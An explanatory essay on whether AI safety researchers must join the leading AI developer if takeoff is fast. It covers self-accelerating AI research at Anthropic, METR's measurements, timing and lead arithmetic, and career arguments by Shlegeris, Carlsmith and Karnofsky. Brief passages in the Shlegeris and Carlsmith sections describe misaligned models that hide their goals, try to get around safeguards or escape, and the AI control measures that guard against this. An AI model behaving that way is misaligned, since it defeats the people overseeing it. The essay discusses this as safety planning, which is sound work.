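# Whether AI safety researchers must work inside the leading AI developer if takeoff is fast

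## The question and the terms it depends on

AI safety researchers try to reduce the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Some work for the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at universities, in government or for nonprofits. People in the field disagree about where a researcher does the most good, and they disagree more strongly about where that would be if AI systems did most AI research themselves. Progress that now takes years might then take weeks, and a handful of people in one company might make the most important decisions.

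Suppose such a company finishes training a model in the spring and does not release it. Its engineers put the model to work on the company's own research, and within a month it is designing, running and interpreting most of the experiments. A few hundred employees know about this. Customers still use last year's product, and regulators, rivals and university researchers can study only that product. By the time anyone outside learns what the unreleased model can do, the company has used it to build a successor.

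Parts of this invented case have already happened. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 measuring how much AI had sped up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the speed-up came from unreleased models that Anthropic had built over the previous six months. METR's staff knew them only by codenames such as Model 3 and Model 4. Unlike in the invented case, people still direct the research at Anthropic.

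A *fast takeoff* is AI's rise from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far greater capability within weeks or months rather than years. The *takeoff window* is the part of the takeoff during which a human decision can still change the outcome. The window may close before the takeoff ends, for instance if the newest models run the leading developer's computers in ways that no employee can follow. Ordinary politics is slow by comparison. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act.

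A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Its *lead* is the time by which its best model, released or not, is ahead of its nearest rival's. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. How much a lead matters depends on the speed of the takeoff. A company with a three-month lead would go through a six-week takeoff alone. If the takeoff lasted a year, a rival could reach the starting point while it was still under way.

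*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own model for its own work, often before or without public release. An *insider* is a safety researcher who works for a frontier developer, and an *outsider* is one who works for a university, government, nonprofit or other body that does not train frontier models. An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside a developer, with access close to an employee's, but does not answer to it. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

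METR's team at Anthropic was in a somewhat similar position. It held about fifteen interviews with staff and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But Anthropic kept the right to redact what METR published. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also described METR's study as separate from the embedded evaluators, in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

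### What "must work inside" can mean

The word "must" can express three claims, each of which needs different evidence. The *exclusive claim* is that outsiders can have no effect once a fast takeoff begins. A single clear counterexample would refute it. The *personal claim* is that a given researcher would do more good inside than in her best job elsewhere. Whether this is true depends on her skills, the company, and who would take the post if she declined it. The *field-wide claim* is that most safety researchers should work inside. Supporting it requires knowing how much the two-hundredth hire would add and what universities, agencies and nonprofits would lose.

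The personal claim can be true even when the other claims are false. Suppose a university researcher develops methods for detecting when a model conceals its reasoning, but can try them only on public models. A developer offers her access to its unreleased model, and no other candidate has her skills, so she would find faults there months earlier than she could from the university. But outsiders also affect what this developer does, since its managers have just restricted the model because of a bad result on a safety test that a nonprofit wrote. The developer has room for five more people like her, while the government agency that checks its safety claims has two specialists and can spare neither. She should therefore join the developer, even though most of her colleagues should stay where they are.

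People who argue about whether safety researchers "must" work inside the leading developer easily confuse one claim with another. Insiders see a new model first, which is a good reason for someone whose work requires the newest model to join the developer. It does not show that people without access are powerless, or that a hundred more researchers with access would each find something new.

### How AI research by AI could produce a fast takeoff

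*Capabilities research*, which aims to make AI models more capable, consists largely of writing code, running experiments and thinking about the results. A sufficiently capable model could do all of this. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, written by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill for the research group Forethought, describes how AI systems that can design more capable systems speed up progress, which yields systems that are even better at design. The paper calls the resulting rapid increase in capability an intelligence explosion. In a *software* intelligence explosion, the gains come from better algorithms and data, without more or better chips. This version is the most likely to be fast, because a company can install a better algorithm on machines it already owns, whereas a chip factory takes years to build.

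The feedback does not guarantee an explosion. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring one about. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why that does not follow. Ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and more capable researchers, human or artificial, may only just make up for it. Their model turns on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by one percent. Progress in capabilities feeds on itself when

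return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Algorithmic efficiency here means the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. The middle term is how much more effective research becomes as the models assisting it improve, and the last is how much those models' capability rises as algorithms improve. If the product is below one, a burst of progress fades unless the company keeps adding staff and chips. If it is exactly one, growth continues at a constant rate. If it is above one, the growth rate keeps rising even with staff and chips held fixed, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration.

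The most obvious limit on the speed of takeoff is computing power. Researchers test new ideas by training models, so a company with a thousand times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips will have a long queue of experiments. Small tests cannot always replace large ones, because many past improvements in algorithms have helped mainly at large scale. The length of training runs is another limit. If a run takes a month, a cleverer researcher may choose a better run but still has to wait for the result.

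Steps that only people can do also limit the pace. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole would go only ten times faster.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) of Forethought estimate how fast AI would progress once it had fully automated AI research, with computing power held fixed. Their model depends on three uncertain quantities: how much full automation initially speeds up software progress, how quickly the returns to further research diminish, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They ran the model many times, drawing each quantity from a range of values. They estimate a chance of about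 60% that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would fit into less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. If a company made three years of progress in one, its board, a regulator or a rival would still have some months to react, but they might have almost no time if it made ten.

These figures are less certain than their precision suggests. The estimate of the limits is based on interviews in which people guessed how far efficiency could rise above that of the human brain. Replying to critics below the post, one author accepted that the true uncertainty was far wider than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would raise the probability of very dramatic outcomes. Such outcomes might also come without warning. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, concludes that extreme scenarios may be difficult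 to detect or rule out in advance.

### How much AI research AI now does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests of AI models show what the models can do but reveal little about how much they help a company's own research. To learn that, outsiders depend on what companies disclose.

Anthropic publishes the most detailed measure, an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. The research organization Epoch AI devised the scale, which runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 4 Claude "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where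 Claude at least does large portions of a task under close direction, and none had reached level 5.

The rise is steep, but the index is self-reported. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic built it from internal records such as Slack messages, and acknowledged that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to assess AI's work is a risk. Leading a larger share of tasks also doesn't necessarily speed up research. If Claude led a quarter of the work but the remaining work limited the pace, Anthropic might advance hardly faster than before.

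Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version of the same report was less definite. In that version, the company's central estimate was a speedup by a factor of just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version.

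METR published its own findings on November 5. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute did not explain it. The estimate depends a good deal on the choice of data. Bot Mutiny reports that it falls to 1.4 when every developer's models are included, and that alternative methods give a range of 1.1 to 2.9. METR's work therefore casts doubt on the August statement that AI had not doubled the pace, but does not overturn it.

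Research can double in pace without the speedup becoming self-sustaining. In September, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models. They put the return to research at about 1 and the response of capability to algorithms at about 6.5. With those values, the speedup sustains itself only if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers had reported working four times as fast with Claude, after a rise of about 16 points between two Claude models. That is roughly 9% a point, which is below the threshold, and the researchers thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high. They also thought the gain per point had probably been growing.

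The calculation relies on employees' estimates of their own productivity, which have since changed. According to The Indian Express, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said in October that they were around twelve times as productive as without AI. A twelvefold gain spread over the same 16 points would roughly meet the threshold, but a newer model presumably represents a larger rise, which would make the result lower. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because employees gave them quickly and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

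METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within twelve months, but Infobae notes that METR had little confidence in this conclusion. Few outsiders can check it because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

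### Four positions on where to work

Some people believe that only those already inside the developer can act in time, because everyone else will learn of a takeoff too late and will not have access to the model.

Others would join the leading company, or help a careful company take the lead, so that people who take the risks seriously make the leading company's decisions.

Opponents refuse to work at any frontier developer. They argue that safety researchers there speed up the race and create a *legitimacy effect*, which is the trust, recruits or political cover that a developer gains from employing respected people.

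Still others would keep safety expertise in universities, government and independent groups, where researchers can produce *exportable research* and are less exposed to *capture*. Exportable research is safety work that a developer elsewhere can adopt with little effort. Capture happens when people who should check an organization gradually take on its interests or outlook.

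## The case that only people inside the developer can act in time

The argument that only insiders can act during a fast takeoff has four premises.

1. The most dangerous models exist first in internal deployment.
2. Only the developer's staff can see those models, the logs of what the models do, and the company's plans for them.
3. Safety measures have no effect until someone builds them into the company's own systems.
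4. The takeoff window is shorter than the time any outside body needs to respond.

If all four premises are true, a person who wants to change the outcome during the window has to work for the developer. Premises 1 and 3 would be just as true if the takeoff lasted ten years. Premise 2 would be partly true, since companies keep secrets however fast the takeoff is, but secrets tend to come out over the years. Premise 4 depends entirely on speed. Without it, the other three show only that insiders have an advantage over outsiders.

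### Who sees the newest models

AI developers already use their models internally for weeks or months before any public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues). Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicts that developers will also use the most advanced future models internally first.

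It is less certain that companies will hold models back for longer. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Of the 20 who clearly addressed what companies would do with a model capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep it internal and a fifth expected a public release.

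Twelve interviewees mentioned that releasing such a model would help competitors. Ten pointed out that chips serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. But ten thought that companies would need the revenue from releasing it. A startup founder said that the developers had to raise another $20 billion every year, which meant showing investors that revenue was growing. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, and found ten of their 25 interviewees through referrals and professional contacts, so the counts are a poor guide to opinion in the wider field.

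Outsiders have few ways of learning about a model that a company has not announced. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that drug companies must send the US Food and Drug Administration their trial plans and results before and during testing, whereas information about internal AI models generally reaches outsiders only when a company chooses to disclose it. Under a California law, SB 53, developers now report to a state office every three months on the risks of their internal models, but if takeoff took two weeks, the next report might come too late.

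In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris guesses that the private information from a job at a frontier developer is worth about as much to him as a crystal ball showing everything he will know two and a half months later. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a group that does safety research outside the developers. Company staff he asked gave similar answers. The figure applies to someone who talks to company researchers all the time, so a less connected outsider would probably miss more. It also leaves out the benefit of using the newest models for one's own research.

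Staff don't see everything either. Shlegeris thinks being a technical employee closes more than half of the knowledge gap between an outside researcher like him and the chief executive. Employees' greatest advantage over outsiders is in knowing how their company trains its models to behave and what goes wrong in that training, but they hear mostly rumors about rival companies.

A delay of two and a half months would leave an outsider much further behind in a fast takeoff. If a company made three years of progress in one year, the outsider would be seven and a half months behind, measured at the old rate of progress. If it made ten years of progress in that year, the outsider would be about two years behind. The delay might also grow. Competition now pushes companies to release models quickly, but Shlegeris expects that a company whose AI had put it solidly ahead would be under less pressure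 to release anything. He thinks he currently knows enough to make reasonable decisions from outside, but that this will probably change.

Some people who replied to Shlegeris thought he had undervalued the view from inside a company. One pointed out that reading about experiments teaches a researcher less than running them. Another said that people in a company work on an idea for years before anyone there knows whether it will succeed. But a third reader thought employees could also become worse informed, because people who believe their company has the secret to something may ignore outside research on it.

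Premise 3 depends least on the speed of takeoff. Safety measures include watching what a model does inside the company, limiting what it can do without a person's approval, and correcting faults in its training. However long the takeoff lasts, someone with access to the company's code and computers has to install these measures, but that person doesn't have to invent them. A university researcher can publish a method for monitoring models, and one employee who has read her paper can install it.

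### The timing condition

Premise 4 compares two lengths of time. A person can help during a takeoff only if

detection + access + analysis + decision < takeoff window

All four delays count from the day the window opens. Detection is the time until someone notices that a model has become dangerous or that a takeoff has begun. Access is the time needed to reach the model, its logs or the relevant documents. Analysis is the time needed to work out what the evidence means, and decision is the time until someone with authority acts on it. Meeting the condition isn't enough, because managers may ignore an employee who brings them good evidence in time.

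The delays in the table below are invented to illustrate the condition. The table includes an embedded evaluator as well as an insider and an ordinary outsider.

| | Insider | Embedded evaluator | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 days | 4 days | 45 days |
| Access | 1 day | 1 day | 14 days |
| Analysis | 5 days | 7 days | 14 days |
| Decision | 4 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| **Total** | **12 days** | **22 days** | **103 days** |
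| Window of two weeks (14 days) | in time | too late | too late |
| Window of three months (91 days) | in time | in time | too late |
| Window of one year (365 days) | in time | in time | in time |

If the window is two weeks, only the insider acts in time, with two days to spare. If she has to wait five days instead of one for logs that another team controls, she needs 16 days and also misses the window. A very short window therefore rules out many insiders too, and leaves the decision to those who already have both access and authority.

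With a window of three months, the outsider finishes 12 days too late, but a small change would let him finish in time. If a law required companies to tell a regulator about a new internal model within two weeks, detection would take 14 days instead of 45, and he would finish on day 72. If instead the insider gave him her findings on day 12 and he then needed the usual time for access, analysis and decision, he would finish on day 70. Whether outsiders can act in a window of this length depends on reporting rules and on what employees may pass on.

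With a window of one year, the insider and the outsider both act in time, so the claim that only insiders can do so would be false. The insider still finishes three months earlier, which could prevent a great deal of harm.

The condition applies only to work that starts after the window opens, and much of the work can start earlier. If a company and a regulator have agreed in advance which test results will stop a model's use, the decision may take only hours. An outsider who published a safety method a year before the takeoff doesn't have to spend time developing it during the takeoff.

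A researcher can also wait to join the company, unless the window is short. If hiring takes 60 days and she then needs the same 12 days as an existing insider, she finishes on day 72, which is too late for a two-week window but in time for a three-month one. In practice she would also need time to learn the company's systems, and a company protecting a secret might stop hiring or keep the secret from new employees.

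### Ten people on the inside

In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Shlegeris had earlier described what a few insiders might do at a company that cared little about their concerns. He distinguishes four regimes by how much caution a developer can or will exercise. In the *safety case* regime, the company takes precautions so strong that the overall risk from AI would be minimal if every developer did the same. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use. Shlegeris usually takes this regime to mean that the company wants less than a 1% chance of its AIs escaping in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% if the model tries hard to get around the safeguards. He thinks competition will probably keep developers from holding themselves to this standard.

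In the *rushed reasonable developer* regime, the company takes the risk fairly seriously but is too hurried to be careful. A *rushed unreasonable developer* is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. In the *existential war* regime, the developer is fighting an enemy whose victory it considers as bad as a takeover by AI, so Shlegeris thinks it should accept much more risk.

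The ten people of the title work for a rushed unreasonable developer. Its leaders occasionally talk about the dangers of AI but do not take misalignment very seriously. A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and the ten worry especially about models that hide such goals. The ten have little political capital. But the company resembles a startup, where people can mostly go ahead with what they want to do, and the ten keep their jobs as long as leaving them alone is easier than firing them.

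The ten can therefore use only measures that need few resources and don't burden anyone else. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing power. The company will drop any measure that makes other employees' work harder, so anything that affects their work has to be very simple. Within their own team, the ten can use methods as complicated as they like. Shlegeris says this has made him more enthusiastic about research into *AI control*, which aims to prevent a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned, because many control methods leave most of the complexity to one team.

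He describes three tasks the ten people could take on. They can collect concrete evidence of risk, which may persuade others to act. They can add safety measures that make the AI less likely to escape or cause some other serious problem. Or they can do alignment research to produce a model they would be as comfortable as possible trusting with further decisions.

The order of safety staff's tasks depends partly on their company's rivals. If several companies are about equally advanced and some are careless, Shlegeris wants safety staff at the careless ones to focus on preventing a catastrophe there. Staff at other companies can do the research that benefits everyone. He suggests that if one careless company is clearly ahead, responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize safety research that the leader can adopt, even over reducing the risks of their own models.

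### How much the company would let them do

Readers of the post disagreed about the 3%. One of them, who had persuaded Shlegeris to use that figure, explained it in the comments. If the company has about a thousand researchers, ten of them would ordinarily get 1% of its computing power. The reader expected these ten to get more because some of their requests would make sense to almost anyone, such as monitoring how employees use the models or training a model to give good forecasts and advice.

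A critic whom other readers call Rohin estimated 0.3%. He also started from 1%, but reduced it because safety teams need less computing power than teams that train new models, and again because the company would presumably value the ten researchers' work less than that of its other researchers. Another reader thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its superalignment team and then taken away. OpenAI had set up that team to work on controlling AI more capable than people.

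Rohin did not think the number mattered much, since he believed the ten could do useful safety work with 0.3%. His main objection was that almost every useful measure disrupts other people's work. Production systems are complicated, and even asking a colleague for information takes up their time. He made a partial exception for monitoring that checks records after the fact. It would make some people's work harder, but probably not by much, and the ten could combine it with analyses the company wanted anyway.

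Readers replied that Rohin was relying too much on his experience at Google, whose systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would work mainly on models in internal use. Rohin accepted that this experience might be misleading him. He also thought that ten safety researchers picked at random would achieve little, though a well-chosen group might get 1% of the computing power. One respondent conceded that at least some of the ten would need drive and political skill that are unusual among safety researchers. Other readers added that a company might separate its teams or move its most advanced work to a small trusted group, in which case the ten might not know what they needed to make safe.

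The difference between 3% and 0.3% of the chips could matter more in a takeoff than it does now, because AI systems would do most of the research and the ten would depend on the models they could run. Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on preparing for risks from advanced AI, has suggested that a few months with human-level AI could yield millions of person-years of work, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. If the company had one million person-years, the ten would get 30,000 with a 3% share and 3,000 with a 0.3% share. Even 3,000 is far more than ten people could check. But each chip would also be worth more to capabilities research, and the company might decide it could no longer spare even 0.3%.

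### What the argument does not imply

Shlegeris concludes that ten such people are much better than none. He wants every major developer, leading or not, to have at least some staff who work hard on misalignment with a minimal budget. He usually advises people who are thinking of leaving a company with very few safety staff to stay, though his advice depends on their skills. He thinks an extra person at Anthropic helps much less with putting safety measures in place, because many people there will already try to do so. Anthropic may still be a good place to do research that other companies can use.

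He also expects far more people worried about catastrophe to be outside the company than inside it, and wants them to multiply what the ten can do. Outsiders can develop methods that work on a small budget before takeoff, so the ten only have to adapt and install them. His view contradicts the exclusive claim that outsiders can have no effect, but it gives some support to the personal claim, for a researcher who could be one of the ten and can bear to work where few colleagues share her worries. It doesn't support the field-wide claim that most of the field must move, since ten people at each of the five frontier developers that Field and colleagues list would make fifty.

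### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, decided to join Anthropic after almost seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, where he largely studied the risks of advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained that he would help write Claude's constitution, or model spec, which sets out how Claude should behave. He thought the work suited his skills and that Anthropic might be the best place for him to help, though he was not confident of it. After years of writing about frontier AI from a distance, he also wanted to see firsthand how a company develops it and to work with the people most likely to put alignment methods into practice.

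Carlsmith considered a strong objection to this job, which is that most of the danger from misalignment may come from models that disobey their instructions, and better instructions would do little about that. He answered that even a model that followed its instructions could cause a catastrophe if they contained mistakes. Many cases also fall between clear obedience and clear disobedience, and these may affect the risk of a takeover. He expected the content of the instructions to affect how well developers can get a model to follow them, and to matter for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

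Carlsmith also replies to people who think the main task is to slow or stop AI development, and that this is best done from outside because companies will resist it. He supports such restraint, and puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits. But he thinks a developer can promote restraint too, by setting good standards for testing, sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting suitable regulation. He is wary of relying on Anthropic to do these things at serious cost to its business.

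These reasons would also apply in a slow takeoff. Carlsmith made the personal claim, for himself and for one kind of work. He acknowledged that working in a company's culture and holding its shares could distort his judgment. He also agreed that the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic was a real concern, and accepted that he would be adding to it. He saw it as a reason for others to think hard about whether nonprofits, governments or other companies needed them more.

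### How to divide people between companies

Karnofsky would concentrate safety talent more than Shlegeris's argument suggests. Of every ten talented people who care a lot about safety, he would send eight or nine to the most responsible company they can think of, and one or two to a company that needs them more. He does not believe that everyone in AI safety should work at Anthropic, or that people can do good safety work only there. He is married to Anthropic's president, and said in his 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in July 2025, that he was not exactly a neutral party.

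Karnofsky argues that people often do better work among colleagues who share their aims, and those who have gone to less careful companies seem to him more disappointed with the result. He also argues that if most of the best safety researchers went to the worst companies, being responsible would no longer help a company recruit. He has seen companies move capabilities researchers into safety work after their safety staff left, so a safety researcher who joins such a company may simply free someone else to return to capabilities research.

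His rule leaves few people for the less careful companies. If one of the five frontier developers counts as the most responsible, putting ten people at each of the other four takes forty. If only one or two in every ten safety researchers go to those four, the field would need 200 to 400 in all. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, preferred to first give every company a minimum number of people who could raise concerns and argue for cheap safety measures. The rest could then go wherever they would do their best work.

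## The case for joining the company that holds the lead

Karnofsky thinks most safety researchers should join the most responsible developer, whether or not it is in the lead. Others want safety researchers to gather at a responsible company that already leads, or that could take the lead with their help. Andreas Kirsch's June 2026 appeal to join Anthropic is one example.

The main argument for joining the leading developer is that its lead gives it time to work on safety. Suppose a developer reaches the start of a takeoff 91 days before its nearest rival, and a takeoff at full speed lasts 42 days. The developer could slow down and take up to 133 days while still finishing no later than the rival, which gives it 91 extra days to test its models, correct faults in their training and protect them from theft. That lead more than triples the time available for a 42-day takeoff, but adds only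 about a quarter to a takeoff that lasts a year.

People who join the leading developer can increase the amount of safety work done before a rival catches up, either by doing that work themselves or by lengthening the lead. A hundred safety researchers with a three-month lead can do 300 person-months of work. Fifty more researchers would raise that to 450, and so would capabilities researchers who lengthened the lead to four and a half months. This argument can therefore justify capabilities research, unlike Shlegeris's case for ten people on the inside. But a longer lead doesn't improve safety if managers use it to move further ahead.

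### Why Anthropic stays at the frontier

Anthropic already believed in 2023 that leading on safety required building advanced models, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. Amodei explained the strategy in an October 2026 reply to a critic, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He calls it a "race to the top", in which Anthropic tries to raise the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. Amodei has found that this works far better if the company is at the frontier.

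Amodei gave an example from recruitment in his November essay, which thezvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

Influence by example is a reason to be near the front, but not necessarily first. After six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei later accepted that the company could have handled this better, and thezvi argues that a company can race to the top from second place too. Influence by example is also slow, because job candidates have to compare employers, and managers have to change what they do. It could spread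 good practices before a takeoff, but would do little during one that lasted six weeks. In a fast takeoff, the case for being first depends mostly on the time a lead provides.

In June, Anthropic wrote that slowing AI's self-improvement would be good but could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* calls this logic circular and asks why an intelligence explosion would be safer at Anthropic than elsewhere. Defenders of the argument can answer that a careful company would stop to fix faults that a careless one would ignore.

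That answer assumes the careful company will stop. Anthropic revised its safety policy early in 2026 and now promises to delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (quoted from Axios by armageddonprose in *Anthropic 'Head of the Safeguards Research Team' Resigns*). So the promise lapses in a close race, and Anthropic itself judges how close the race is.

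### What a six-week delay costs

A delay uses up some of the lead, and how much depends on what the rival does in the meantime:

remaining lead = initial lead − rival's pace × length of delay

The rival's pace is 1 if it carries on as before, 0 if it stops too, and 2 if it doubles its speed. The table applies this to a delay of six weeks (42 days) and assumes that the leader makes no progress during it.

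| Rival's pace during the delay | Lead of one month (30 days) | Lead of three months (91 days) | Lead of six months (182 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops too (0) | 30 days ahead | 91 days ahead | 182 days ahead |
| Half speed (0.5) | 9 days ahead | 70 days ahead | 161 days ahead |
| Unchanged (1) | 12 days behind | 49 days ahead | 140 days ahead |
| Half as fast again (1.5) | 33 days behind | 28 days ahead | 119 days ahead |
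| Doubled (2) | 54 days behind | 7 days ahead | 98 days ahead |

If the leading company slows down and its rival doesn't, a company with a one-month lead falls behind. The same slowdown uses up nearly half of a three-month lead and less than a quarter of a six-month lead.

A rival that speeds up may also maintain its new pace. If it works 50% faster, a company that started with a three-month lead resumes work with 28 days of it left and loses those within another 56 days. It isn't obvious that a rival could do this. One that already uses all its chips and staff has little spare capacity, though it could move people from products or safety to capabilities research.

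Whether the leader should risk a delay depends on how much safer the delay would make its model and how much worse it would be for another company to lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) supposed that things have an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance if another company does, and concluded that stopping alone would be a bad bet for Anthropic.

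The same figures can favor a short delay. Suppose six weeks of safety work would raise Anthropic's chance of success from 80% to 85%, and *p* is the probability that the delay hands the lead to a company with a 60% chance. The delay improves the overall odds if

85(1 − *p*) + 60*p* > 80

which is true when *p* is below 20%. A company with a six-month lead could easily meet that condition. A company with a one-month lead probably couldn't, unless it had good reason to think its rivals would slow down too.

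### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. According to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

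Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were now following them.

The transfers suggest that a company can move capabilities staff into safety work when its managers want to, which supports one part of the case for joining the leader. They also weaken the claim that safety researchers must be there beforehand, because the company filled these posts with its own staff. Some of the transferred staff may lack safety experience, however, and managers could move them back.

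The security work may also make up for some of the lead lost to the delay, because a company could lose its whole lead in a day if someone stole its model weights. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei had earlier cited another delay. Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, and he thought it had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But Anthropic could use the models in its own research throughout, so it mainly gave up a commercial advantage. Delaying the training of a new model is a better test of whether a company will give up the lead that matters in a takeoff, because the company doesn't have the new model during the delay either.

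Outsiders can't tell how much of its lead Anthropic gave up in November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic had told investors in October, before its stock market listing, that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches takes this as a reason to believe that the schedule really changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the company released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9, so work on other models had not stopped.

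A developer can also make large gains without new pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published figures on December 4 that IT之家 summarized in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Much of the improvement can come from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage that rewards a model for completing tasks. If Anthropic kept improving its existing models this way, a six-week delay may have shortened its lead by much less than six weeks.

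The announcement shows that a company that had just gone public was willing to tell its shareholders it would slow part of its work for safety, but it is almost no evidence of how rivals respond. OpenAI had already slowed parts of its model development and paused some training by September, according to Mint's *Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quits over AI safety*. If OpenAI also moves slowly this winter, its own earlier problems could explain that as well as Anthropic's example could. To measure the effect of the delay, someone would need to know what rivals had planned before they heard of it.

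### Shaya Zarkesh's objection

Shaya Zarkesh, a researcher who had left Anthropic about three months earlier, published an open letter to his former colleagues on December 1. He believes that Anthropic advances AI capabilities largely because it does not trust anyone else to lead, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*. He worries that this gives the company an institutional incentive to be pessimistic about its competitors' intentions, especially those of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

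If a company is racing because its rivals are careless, evidence that a rival has become careful is evidence against racing. People who have built their careers on Anthropic's lead have a motive to dismiss such evidence as publicity. They may also find it easy to excuse faster capabilities research, since they believe a longer lead makes the world safer. A researcher who joined because of the lead would face the same pressure.

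Zarkesh thinks the race to the top has failed because Anthropic has not communicated deeply enough with the rest of the industry. He argues that a company can hardly lead by example once it has alienated the people it wants to influence. He criticizes Amodei's November essay for giving a single sentence to an important safety disclosure by OpenAI. While at Anthropic, he described its culture as a hive mind, and he now thinks he himself was too prejudiced against Altman. He still praises Anthropic's research, its work on regulation and its sacrifices for safety.

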